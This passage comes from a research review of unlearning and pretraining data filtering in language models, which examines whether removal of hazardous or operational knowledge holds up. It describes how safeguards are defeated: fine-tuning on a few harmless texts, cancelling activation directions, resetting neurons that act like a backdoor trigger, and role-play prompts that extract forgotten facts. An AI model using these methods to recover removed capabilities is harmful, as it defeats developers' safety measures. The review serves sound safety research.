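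The benign questions came from the same machine-written collection as the retain set, so they show that LIRA preserved the kind of computing knowledge it had been trained to preserve. RMU, with a Wikipedia retain set, did worse at preserving knowledge of computer security. The questions are weaker evidence about kinds of knowledge that the collection left out.

A score of 37% looks like a half-finished job, since guessing gives 25%. Easley and Farquhar argue that it may be the right score. They read 128 questions from WMDP-Cyber and judged that 20 of them did not test dangerous knowledge at all. Their examples ask which command changes a file's permissions, which shell operator runs a job in the background, and which of several programs compresses files. A model that answered all 20 correctly and guessed the other 108 would score

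(20 + 0.25 × 108) / 128 = 37%

All three examples are plain system administration. If the sample is typical, these two researchers would want a model to keep answering about 16% of the questions in WMDP-Cyber, and at least some of those test operational knowledge. Someone trying to remove operational knowledge would want the model to get those questions wrong. The overall score doesn't distinguish the two outcomes, because a model that had forgotten the file permissions command but remembered some of the exploits could also score 37%. Separate scores for the 20 harmless questions would be the closest thing to a direct measurement of what unlearning does to operational knowledge, but Easley and Farquhar report only the total.

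### The forget set draws the boundary

An unlearning method identifies cybersecurity knowledge only through the texts in the forget set. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) investigated how much the choice of texts matters and whether a language model could write them. Their generator needs only the name of a subject. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, divides the subject into 10 areas and lists 20 points per area for each of four kinds of reader, from elementary school pupils to PhD students. It then writes five short textbook chapters on each of the 800 points. The 20,000 longest sentences become the forget set.

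They compared this synthetic textbook with the forget set of Li, Pan and colleagues and with three alternatives: material from CTFTime, a website about hacking competitions; passages that GPT-4o-mini picked out of large public corpora; and lists of key facts that the same model wrote from the keyword alone. Here are the results of RMU on Mistral-7B, in per cent. GSM8K tests whether the model can write out solutions to school mathematics problems.

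| Forget set | WMDP-Cyber | GSM8K | MMLU, all subjects | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.5 | 50.2 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Expert-curated | 24.4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 64.3 |
| CTFTime | 27.0 | 4.5 | 59.7 | 65.3 |
| Synthetic textbook | 24.4 | 48.7 | 59.7 | 64.7 |
| Filtered from corpora | 26.6 | 29.0 | 59.6 | 64.7 |
| Key facts from a keyword | 23.0 | 49.6 | 59.8 | 65.0 |

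After unlearning with the CTFTime texts, the model lost nearly all its ability to solve written arithmetic problems, while its scores on MMLU and on computer security hardly changed. The unlearning would have looked successful from the multiple-choice results alone. This is worrying for system administration, because repairing a server is much more like writing out a solution than choosing a letter. Zhu and colleagues don't explain the loss. Accounts of hacking competitions probably contain a lot of code, numbers and step-by-step working, and unlearning may have damaged the model's ability to handle those along with its knowledge of hacking.

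Unlearning also left computer security scores intact for every forget set in the table, whereas Li, Pan and colleagues found damage using the same method on a closely related model. Zhu and colleagues searched through many settings and averaged the three best, and they removed cybersecurity without biology. Either choice might account for the difference. But the result did not carry over to Llama 3 8B, which fell to 25% on computer security, the level of chance, and from 75.3% to 51.8% on GSM8K after RMU with the expert-curated forget set. (A copy treated with another method still scored 79% on computer security, so the original presumably knew the subject well.) Each of the five forget sets pushed computer security below 40% in at least one combination of the study's two models and three unlearning methods.

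Zhu and colleagues conclude that the synthetic textbook is about as good as the expert-curated set. Their overall score rises with a lower WMDP result and with higher results on GSM8K, trivia questions and MMLU as a whole, so losing computer security knowledge barely affects it. They also used the WMDP-Cyber questions themselves to choose the best settings, which makes all the forget sets look somewhat more effective than they would be in practice.

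The synthetic textbook covers much more than the expert-curated set, which is limited to detailed offensive material. A cybersecurity textbook partly written for elementary school pupils will also cover strong passwords and software updates. The same kind of generator could produce a textbook on system administration just as easily, and the result would presumably read like the manuals that engineers use.

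### Losing a fact and declining to state it

A model that does not answer a question may have lost the relevant fact, or it may have kept the fact and learned to decline. Older unlearning methods are designed to remove the fact, without specifying what the model should say instead. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, show the problems this can cause, using questions from WMDP's biology section. A model treated with NPO answered one question with a string of repeated symbols but gave the information when asked in Spanish. Gradient difference damaged answers to both hazardous and harmless questions.

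Liao and colleagues argue that unlearning should cover all the ways of expressing the same piece of knowledge, which they call the "unlearning scope", and that developers should specify what the model should answer instead. In their method, a strong reasoning model writes a target for each example in the forget set, made up of reasoning about the question followed by a suitable refusal. The model undergoing unlearning then trains on these targets in the ordinary way, with an added loss, based on gradient ascent, to erase what it had memorised. They report that this beats earlier methods on WMDP at both forgetting the targeted knowledge and retaining the rest, and that the model explains why it is declining.

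However, a model can hardly reason that a question falls within a forbidden subject without knowing something about that subject, so a coherent refusal after this kind of training is no evidence that the knowledge is gone. The same doubt applies to AGTAO, which Li, Zhang and colleagues praise for answering hazardous questions with fluent refusals.

To check whether RMU removes knowledge, Li, Pan and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the right answer from the activations of models treated with it. Trained on half of the WMDP questions and tested on the other half, the probe did only slightly better than chance at every layer. They also ran an automatic search for a string of text that would make Yi-34B answer a question it had been refusing. The original model answered in under 50 steps, while the unlearned one was still producing gibberish after 2,500. This suggests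 that RMU does more than teach a model to refuse, though they tried the search on only one question from each subject. It doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because fine-tuning on the forget set restored the WMDP-Cyber score. Easley and Farquhar likewise acknowledge that LIRA may make knowledge inexpressible without removing it.

An engineer will notice if a model refuses to answer or produces gibberish. But a model that has lost its knowledge of a default setting and still writes fluently may well make up a value, and the engineer could put the wrong value into a configuration file.

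### Knowledge as common as a default setting

Nobody appears to have run these methods on default settings, so we can only infer their effect there. The nearest case may be another experiment by Li, Pan and colleagues, who used RMU to remove ordinary academic subjects from Zephyr-7B, with passages from openly licensed textbooks as forget sets.

| Subject removed | Score on that subject (%) | Related subject | Score on related subject (%) |
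|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 |
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 |

High-school economics must be very common in training data, yet the model's score on it fell almost to chance. RMU does not seem to spare a subject for being common, presumably because it disrupts the processing of anything that resembles the forget set and so doesn't need to find each fact. The damage to related subjects varied. The model's econometrics score fell only a little, but its jurisprudence score, corrected for guessing, fell to about a quarter of its original value.

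System administration looks harder to separate from related knowledge than economics does, and in this it resembles law. Text about economics is fairly easy to recognise, but default settings turn up in manuals, source code, forum answers and error messages, next to almost everything else that a model knows about computers. A method that damages whatever resembles the forget set could therefore damage much of the model's other computing knowledge.

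How often a fact occurs may matter more when the aim is to remove that fact rather than a whole subject. The more documents contain the fact, the smaller the share of them a forget set can include. Li, Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which SCRUB, one of the methods they compared with RMU, performed poorly when most of the relevant training examples were missing, and they suspect this is partly why it did badly on WMDP. Common facts also take many forms. The default port for web traffic appears as a sentence in a textbook, a number in a configuration file and part of a command. If changing the language was enough to get around NPO, changing the form might be too. None of the experiments described here sorted questions by how often the underlying fact occurs in the training data, so they don't measure the size of this effect.

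A carefully chosen retain set would not solve the problem, because the same texts belong in both sets. RMU's formula shows what happens to a token that appears equally often in both sets. If training could set its activations freely, the total loss would be lowest at

original activations + (c·u − original activations) / (1 + α)

With α at 1,200, the value Li, Pan and colleagues used for Zephyr-7B, the activations would move less than a thousandth of the way towards the target, and the model would forget almost nothing. With α at 1, the activations would move halfway.

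## How easily unlearned knowledge returns

A model that scores 28% on WMDP-Cyber after unlearning may have lost the answers, or it may get the same score because it still stores them in its parameters but can't produce them. Li, Pan and colleagues saw recovery after fine-tuning on the forget set, which fits both explanations because that set covers the tested material and could have taught it to the model again.

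To test whether an unlearned model is relearning the knowledge or still had it, researchers can fine-tune the model on texts that don't contain the answers. The model cannot learn the answers from those texts, so any that return must have been in the model all along. A model that had lost the knowledge would do no better after this training than a model that never had it.

Hu and colleagues, in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), fine-tuned unlearned models on public articles, part of the forget set, or text from another language model. They also fine-tuned a control model, which had never learned the facts in question, on the same texts. On two tests that search the answers for keywords, one of them about TOFU's invented authors, the control model scored 0% both before and after the training. If an unlearned model improves on such a test, the improvement comes from something it already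 knew.

### A handful of texts

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, measured how little training it takes to bring back unlearned knowledge. They used the public RMU-treated copy of Zephyr-7B and made two more copies. They treated one with NPO plus a retain loss, and the other with direct preference optimization (DPO), an ordinary kind of safety training that teaches a model to prefer refusals to answers.

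The clearest result is in biology, where the original model knew more. RMU lowered its score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on ten texts from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material by design, raised the score to 61.6%. MMLU fell by less than two points. The same ten-text training brought the NPO copy to 52.7% and the DPO copy to 57.0%. Training on a thousand such texts fully restored all three.

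The reported cybersecurity result is the best from five forget-set texts. The original model scored 42.6% on WMDP-Cyber. The last two columns are corrected for guessing.

| Treatment | Score before fine-tuning (%) | Score after five texts (%) | Knowledge retained before (%) | Knowledge retained after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 27.7 | 41.7 | 15 | 95 |
| NPO | 32.7 | 40.0 | 44 | 85 |
| DPO | 33.5 | 40.0 | 48 | 85 |

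The RMU copy gained 14 points, or about 280 questions. These five texts were about hacking, so they could have taught the model something, but they are very unlikely to contain that many answers. Łucki and colleagues warn that the cyber results are more volatile than the biology ones because the original model was never far above chance.

RMU looked the most thorough of the three treatments but was the easiest to reverse. Cancelling certain directions in the activations restored its WMDP-Cyber score to 41.6% without any training, which makes sense because RMU works by pushing activations in one fixed direction. NPO was harder to reverse in biology, but it reduced general ability more, lowering MMLU from 58.1% to 52.1%. Łucki and colleagues see little fundamental difference between unlearning and teaching a model to refuse. They also describe work by Che and colleagues, first presented in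 2024, which used off-the-shelf methods to attack eight techniques for removing capabilities, including RMU, and found all eight susceptible, some much more than others.

The 100-token string also comes from Łucki and colleagues. Feng and colleagues objected that the string itself could carry the answers, but this objection is much weaker against the ten biology texts, since nobody tuned those texts to produce correct answers.

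### Training on some facts and testing on others

Some doubt remains when the fine-tuning texts and the test come from the same field, because one fact may help a model work out another. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test designed to address this problem.

They begin with a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. (The answer is 1948.) If unlearning has removed this fact, the parameters should look just as they would in a world where the answer was 1949, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

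I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the right answer, θ stands for the parameters after the original training and U(θ) for the parameters after unlearning. I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If it is zero, then no method of any kind could extract the answer from the parameters with better success than guessing.

This quantity is impractical to compute for a real model, so Deeb and Roger look for evidence of it. They collect facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearn all of them. They then randomly split the facts into a large set T and a small set V, fine-tune the unlearned model on T, and test it on V.

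Training on T cannot teach the model the facts in V, because the two sets are independent. But the developer applied the same unlearning to both. If that unlearning only blocked access to the facts, training on T may remove the block for V as well, and the model will again answer questions about V correctly. If unlearning erased the facts, accuracy on V should stay near chance. Recovery on V is therefore evidence that the facts remained, but a low score does not prove they were erased, because the fine-tuning may have been too weak to remove the block.

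Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. The facts came from twentieth-century history, from MMLU and from a filtered version of WMDP. They tried RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, and concentrated on cases where unlearning had cost at most 5% of the accuracy on the retained material. The result is a ratio:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model on V) / (accuracy of the original model on V)

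with both accuracies taken after fine-tuning on T. For knowledge from pretraining, fine-tuning recovered at least 88% with every method.

The recovery rate is not corrected for guessing, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge the attack recovers. If the original model scores 65% on four-choice questions, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 57%. Guessing alone scores 25%, so a model that had lost everything would still have a recovery rate of 38%. Correcting for guessing gives (57 − 25) / (65 − 25), or 80% of the knowledge, which is still far from removal.

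Deeb and Roger had to filter WMDP because some of its questions test skills and others share the same piece of information. Their result is therefore about facts. It doesn't show how well unlearning would remove routines or general skill, although there is no obvious reason to expect those to be easier to erase.

Default port numbers would suit this test well because one database's default port reveals almost nothing about another's. If a model relearned half of the port numbers and then produced the other half, unlearning would clearly not have erased them. File locations would be a poor choice because the *Filesystem Hierarchy Standard* puts configuration files in one place, so a model could infer many locations from a few examples even if unlearning had erased every one. Inferred locations would still be as useful to an intruder as remembered ones.

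### What happens inside the unlearned models

Both of those experiments date from 2024, and there are now many more methods. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that other researchers had unlearned for WMDP-Cyber, and found that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. Their work, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, came out on 23 November from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic.

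The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) that some of the unlearned models scored close to 25% under the usual letter-based marking. But when the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the full text of each answer, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

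This alone is weak evidence, since the wording of a right answer can make it more probable regardless of what the model knows. Stronger evidence comes from individual neurons, small units within a layer that each add a fixed pattern to the activations when they fire. In several models, returning a few dozen of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. So few neurons are unlikely to have held the answers themselves, and were more probably blocking access to them.

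The blocking seems to happen in two main ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that makes the later calculations go wrong. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Most of the methods with the best scores work this way. In other models, including those treated with gradient ascent and NPO, the answer appears to form about halfway through the layers and then disappear near the output. For two further methods, K-FADE and CUT, 凤凰网 reports that cancelling a single direction in the activations raised how often the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

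A trigger would also explain why one stray term from the forget set could ruin a model's answers to unrelated questions in Thaker and colleagues' experiment. This looks doubly bad for system administration, because an engineer can set off the trigger by accident and someone with access to the parameters can disable it.

### Recovery by prompting alone

The evidence so far depends on access to a model's parameters or activations. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (30 November 2026) reports a study that used only prompts. News coverage highlighted the result that the researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, a figure that needs some explanation.

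In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft taught Llama 3.2 3B about TOFU's 200 invented authors, then made it unlearn two of them, with 20 questions on each. A second language model rewrote the questions in eight styles, such as role-play or an appeal to authority, and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and an attempt succeeded if it scored above 0.2.

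Forget quality in the table below measures how closely a model's behaviour on the forgotten questions resembles that of a model never trained on the two authors, and higher is better. SimNPO is a simplified NPO, and AltPO also trains the model towards plausible alternative answers.

| Method | Forget quality | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5 |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 |
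| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 |

The 84.3% figure is RMU's average over 40 questions about two fictional people, and RMU did worst of the methods on the ordinary test. For the three methods that had seemed to work, the figure ranged from 72.8% to 75.3%, still close to the result with no unlearning.

It is less clear how many of these successes are recovered knowledge. The paper's main example is a SimNPO model that correctly gives an author's birthplace as Kuwait City. The author's name is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, so a model with no information about him might well give the same answer. Deeb and Roger's standard would exclude this fact from the test. Running the same attacks on a model that was never trained on the two authors would provide a baseline for the 87.5%. Gupta and colleagues also had a person check ten responses, and the automatic verdict was right on seven. Two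 of the three errors were wrong answers counted as leaks.

Plain questions in seven other languages recovered far less, 2.95% across all four methods. German scored highest, at 10%, and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese all scored zero. These low scores may partly reflect the measure, which counts words shared with a reference answer. They also contrast with the work of Liao and colleagues, where a Spanish question got around NPO.

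The true problem may be larger than the TOFU results show. The model learned about the fictitious writers in TOFU through fine-tuning, shortly before it unlearned them. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that tests on such facts make unlearning look more durable than it is for facts learned in pretraining, such as default settings.

### Unlearning methods built to last

Several groups have tried to make unlearning survive fine-tuning. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, suspect that ordinary unlearning stops too soon. Once the unwanted knowledge is dormant, it no longer affects the model's output, so the gradient can no longer be used to locate it. MUDMAN therefore trains a copy of the model on the forget set, as an attacker would, which reactivates the knowledge. It then computes the changes that would make the copy worse at the forget set and applies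 them to the main model.

A second component, disruption masking, limits the collateral damage. For each parameter, let g_u be the gradient for unlearning and g_r the gradient for keeping performance on the retain set. The update uses

g_u if g_u and g_r have the same sign, and 0 otherwise

so a parameter moves only if the move should help the retained material or at least not harm it. (The retain gradient is a running average over recent batches.) Finally, MUDMAN rescales the unlearning gradient so that the push doesn't fade as training goes on.

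Sondej and colleagues report that MUDMAN outperformed TAR, an earlier method that also simulates the attack, by 40%. To make the comparison cleaner, they tested TAR without its first stage. Disruption masking accounted for most of the gain. The experiments removed biology knowledge and the ability to write Python from models with between 14 million and 1 billion parameters, and did not test cybersecurity knowledge.

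The MUDMAN paper rejected any biology run in which the MMLU score fell by more than one point, but it left out MMLU's questions on biology and health, where damage to neighbouring subjects would appear. The damage to other knowledge therefore looks small on the questions that were used, but its full extent is unknown.

It is also unclear whether MUDMAN erases any knowledge. It worked best when it changed only the parameters that can switch neurons off. Sondej and colleagues think this is because a switched-off neuron receives no gradient, so fine-tuning cannot turn it back on. If they are right, some of the knowledge may still be in the model but harder to recover. They acknowledge that they tested only with fine-tuning and that Deeb and Roger's method could help settle the question. The neuron study also lists TAR among the methods that suppress answers near the output, which is another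 reason for caution.

Disruption masking would preserve a model's engineering ability but remove almost none of the operational knowledge that engineers use. The mask blocks an update to a parameter when the gradients for forgetting and retaining have opposite signs. For a text that belongs in both the forget set and the retain set, those gradients point in almost exactly opposite directions, so the mask blocks nearly every update.

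Fan and colleagues (2025) borrow sharpness-aware training, which looks for parameter settings where small changes make little difference to the loss. This is meant to keep a short round of fine-tuning, which makes small changes, from undoing as much of the unlearning. Lee and colleagues go further in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) and train a fresh model to imitate the outputs of an unlearned one. Knowledge that remains in the first model but never appears in its outputs has no obvious way to reach the second. Training another model takes much more computing power than ordinary unlearning. Default settings might also still reach the new model, since they can appear incidentally in any code or configuration that the unlearned model writes for it to copy.

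How durable a method looks depends heavily on the attack, and a method can pass one relearning test and fail another. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), another study on TOFU, found that fine-tuning on a mixture of forget-set and retain-set texts recovered the most knowledge, while texts from a single source or only indirectly related texts recovered little. A method called FRP resisted the mixture best in every test, but the ranking of methods was less stable under the weaker attacks. The weak effect of indirectly related texts contrasts with the ten biology texts that reversed RMU. The difference may come from the methods or from TOFU's invented facts. Shankar and colleagues, whose survey runs to mid-2026, found no method that reliably achieves true forgetting.

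### Who can restore the knowledge

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it requires either a copy of them or a service that will do the training. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has that copy, and the developer will normally never know that they fine-tuned it. The RMU model whose unlearned knowledge Łucki and colleagues restored was publicly available to download.

An ordinary user of a hosted model can only send it text, because the provider keeps the parameters. Shankar and colleagues call this black-box access. It rules out relearning, cancelling directions and resetting neurons. They think that suppressing knowledge is enough to stop casual questions but not a determined and systematic search, and the results of Gupta and colleagues are consistent with this. The provider also has other defences, such as watching for suspicious use and closing accounts.

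Some providers offer fine-tuning as a service, and Hu and colleagues include both this route and training on one's own machine in their design. A provider can inspect the data customers submit, but the ten biology texts contained nothing hazardous, so an inspector looking for dangerous material would have had no reason to reject them.

Even perfect erasure would not stop someone with the parameters from teaching the model again, as Łucki and colleagues point out. It would only take more work, because five texts would no longer be enough and the person would need material covering each program whose defaults the model should know. Comparable material may be hard to find for hazardous biology, but for system administration it is mostly in the public manuals.

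Unlearned knowledge might also return by accident. A company that adopts an open-weight model may well fine-tune it on its own manuals, configuration files and repair tickets. If the developer had removed operational knowledge from that model, this training data would be very similar to the forget set.

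## Filtering whole documents out of the training data

Unlike most unlearning, data filtering should leave nothing in the parameters that a little fine-tuning could recover. But the developer has to choose what to remove before training starts, from a corpus far too large for anyone to read. Developers still filter their data, and GovAI's August 2026 report *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists filtering among five current safeguard practices.

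The most detailed public experiment concerns biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch with and without texts about the subjects that WMDP's biology questions cover. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains open models.

### From a blocklist to a new model

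The pretraining corpus had about 410 million web documents, or 500 billion tokens. Mid-training added 50 billion tokens, half of them from the web and the rest from sources such as scientific papers, Wikipedia and question-and-answer sites.

The filter starts with a blocklist. The team gave Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, 15,231 papers from WMDP's biology forget set and had it pick out scientific terms that rarely occur in general text. The model then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. The team kept a term only if the forget-set papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in their collection of biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly". A simple text search counts them in every document, and a document with fewer than two goes straight into the training data. At this point, 91.58% of pretraining documents and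 90.64% of mid-training documents passed.

The remaining documents went to a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT-Large that O'Brien and colleagues had fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge can appear in other kinds of writing, so the team also had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. The classifier estimates the probability that a document is about one of the unwanted subjects. The team removed every document that scored above 0.0105, or about 1%, because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

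They then trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, replacing whatever the filter had removed with other text. Since the models differed only in their data, any large difference in their knowledge should come from the filter. Building and running the whole filtering pipeline added at most 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

The team focused on two versions. The "strong filter" deletes every document the blocklist catches, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of mid-training documents. The "weak filter" does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier in mid-training, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

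### What the filtered models knew

WMDP's biology questions are easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three models that saw only the answer options all got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right. O'Brien and colleagues left those 405 out of their multiple-choice test. They also ran a test in which the model never sees the options together, and its answer is judged by comparing the probabilities it gives to the full text of each option. Guessing gives 25% on both tests. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

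| Filter | Dangerous biology, multiple choice | Dangerous biology, full text | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Classifier in both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The measured effect of filtering depends on the test. After the correction for guessing, the model with the weak filter has 50% of the unfiltered model's knowledge on the multiple-choice test but only 16% on the full-text test. With the strong filter, the figures are 58% and 0%. The multiple-choice figures are probably too high, because the team dropped a question only if all three models could answer it blind, so questions that two of them could guess stayed in.

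General ability held up well, considering that the filter deleted about one document in twelve. The weak filter's slightly better average comes mostly from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the score rose from 47% to 54%. There is no obvious reason why removing virology papers would raise that score, so small differences in the average don't mean much.

Such a filter is most likely to harm a model's knowledge of ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues tested high-school and college biology separately and charted the scores. They describe the effects on general capabilities as minor, but their stronger claim of no net degradation covers only abilities outside biology.

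### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

To see whether the models would stay ignorant, the team fine-tuned them on WMDP's biology forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The test was demanding because the set includes papers that the question writers used. The longest earlier attack of this kind in their comparison ran for 3,000 steps.

All the models improved, but the filtered ones still ended up noticeably worse than the unfiltered one. For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking, which scrambles the activations on unwanted text as RMU does, to the unfiltered model. The treated model's score soon returned to that of the untreated model. Circuit breaking also failed when the team fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, but that fine-tuning did not improve the filtered models' scores. Greater resistance to fine-tuning is the clearest advantage of filtering over unlearning,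 given that ten harmless biology texts were enough to reverse most of the effect of RMU.

In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues claim only "tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness" for filtering. They don't expect a filter to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data, and it offers no protection against facts that a user supplies in the prompt. They concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very many, since anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the real obstacle would be finding suitable texts, and they point to the high cost of making WMDP.

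The researchers also had a language model rewrite the forget set with wrong facts, then mixed the result into the mid-training data. In most tests this failed to make the filtered models more resistant, and it often raised their scores on dangerous biology, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them guess.

### How good the classifier has to be

Anthropic ran a similar experiment at about the same time, filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six kinds of classifier. The simplest searched for names from a list of dangerous items. Another counted words and pairs of words. Others compared how well a model trained on harmful text predicted a document with how well an ordinary model did. The one that needed the most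 computing power used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the company's main models, to judge each document against written rules.

They scored most of these by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are targets) and recall (the share of targets that the classifier flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task reached 0.94. Running Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the small model for the first pass and tried Sonnet as a second check on what it flagged. The second check made the results worse, and models trained on the doubly checked data knew slightly more about weapons than models trained on unfiltered data. This is probably because the F1 scores were measured on documents that language models had written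 for the purpose, which differ from real web pages. The same problem could affect any filter whose developers report only its accuracy on a test set.

With the small model alone, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. After the correction for guessing, that is a 33% reduction, so about two thirds of the hazardous knowledge remained. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on MMLU, on ordinary chemistry and biology questions, or in how well the model predicted prose and code. Mathematics scores rose at some filter settings and fell at others. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would reverse the reduction.

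The result for code is reassuring only for filters aimed at weapons. Text about nerve agents has little to do with programming, but a filter for operational knowledge would have to delete some of the text that teaches programming.

### Protein models, where fine-tuning undid the filter

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) found much less resistance. The study, by researchers from AISI, Oxford and other institutions, used models that read proteins instead of words. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and the models learn by filling in hidden letters. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on a full protein database and some on the database without viral proteins.

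The filter worked as intended. In one test, the models predicted how mutations change the way a protein works. The score measured how well a model's ranking of mutations matched laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Between the smallest and the largest model size, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it, so the effect of filtering grew with scale. On other proteins, both scores rose by 0.23.

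Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins that the filter had removed, which restored almost all of the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor and cost 47 to 79 dollars. For the two smallest, it took almost no time or money. Even fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory data about *non*-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap in predicting viral mutations between it and the unfiltered model without that fine-tuning. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes the method as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

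The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. A common estimate of training cost is six calculations per parameter per token. By that estimate, the attack in *Deep Ignorance* took

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 13 × 10^18 calculations

and full recovery of the largest protein model took between 14 and 24 × 10^18. O'Brien and colleagues may simply have stopped too early to see a full recovery. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a fine-tuning run like theirs costs about $50 and that reversing the language-model filter would cost less than $100, assuming the right texts are at hand. But that prices a run after which the filtered models were still behind, so full recovery might cost more.

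The supply of texts was also very different. The protein researchers could fine-tune on the removed sequences themselves. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 24,453 papers, a small sample of the large and varied body of text that the attacker was trying to replace. The blocklist had deleted some 35 million documents from the pretraining corpus. Most of those were probably harmless, but based on the classifier's scores, almost 4 million would be more likely than not to be targets.

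The amount of fine-tuning needed to recover filtered knowledge also depends on how recovery is measured. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of a corpus of educational web pages, then fine-tuned the models on medical papers. They considered a model recovered once it could predict unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered model could. With 1 billion parameters, this took about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. So little text can't contain much medicine, but it may be enough to teach a model the style of medical papers, which would improve its predictions without enabling it to answer many more exam questions.

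Glarou and Jaggi also took one step of gradient ascent on some of the deleted documents every 50 steps of pretraining, so that the model kept getting worse at medical text while it learned everything else. The same recovery then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many, though that is still only about a shelf of books. The model was also somewhat worse at ordinary biology questions than after filtering alone.

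### Where the operational text is

Nobody seems to have measured how much of a training corpus is about system administration, so what follows is inferred from what the corpora contain.

Biology literature is relatively easy for a filter to find. Most of the documents that the filters removed from the mid-training data in *Deep Ignorance* were academic papers, which come from identifiable collections, follow a standard form and use terms that rarely occur elsewhere. Filtering was even easier for the protein researchers, because their database labels each protein with the organism it comes from.

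Outside the scientific literature, the biology filter removed some documents that had little to do with biology, including a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic and a news report on oil prices. O'Brien and colleagues judged that most of its removals from Stack Exchange were probably mistakes. It removed a question about how to protect a compiled .NET program from reverse engineering, even though the classifier's training data had included texts about hacking labelled as harmless.

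Sites like Stack Exchange would be a main target of a filter for operational knowledge. They supplied about 2.5 million documents and 2.8% of the tokens in that mid-training mixture. Judging by the sources of the Common Pile, manuals, bug reports, chat logs and code repositories would contain more of it. A developer could drop some of these sources entirely, but the model would lose much programming knowledge as well.

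A blocklist would also work less well for system administration than for biology. The biology list relies on terms that appear mostly in the unwanted texts, such as the names of virus families. The corresponding administrationterms are "port", "service", "password" and "configuration", which occur throughout writing about computers, so few of them would pass the 40% rule. The names of specific programs and files are more distinctive, but searching for them would also flag most of the projects that use them.

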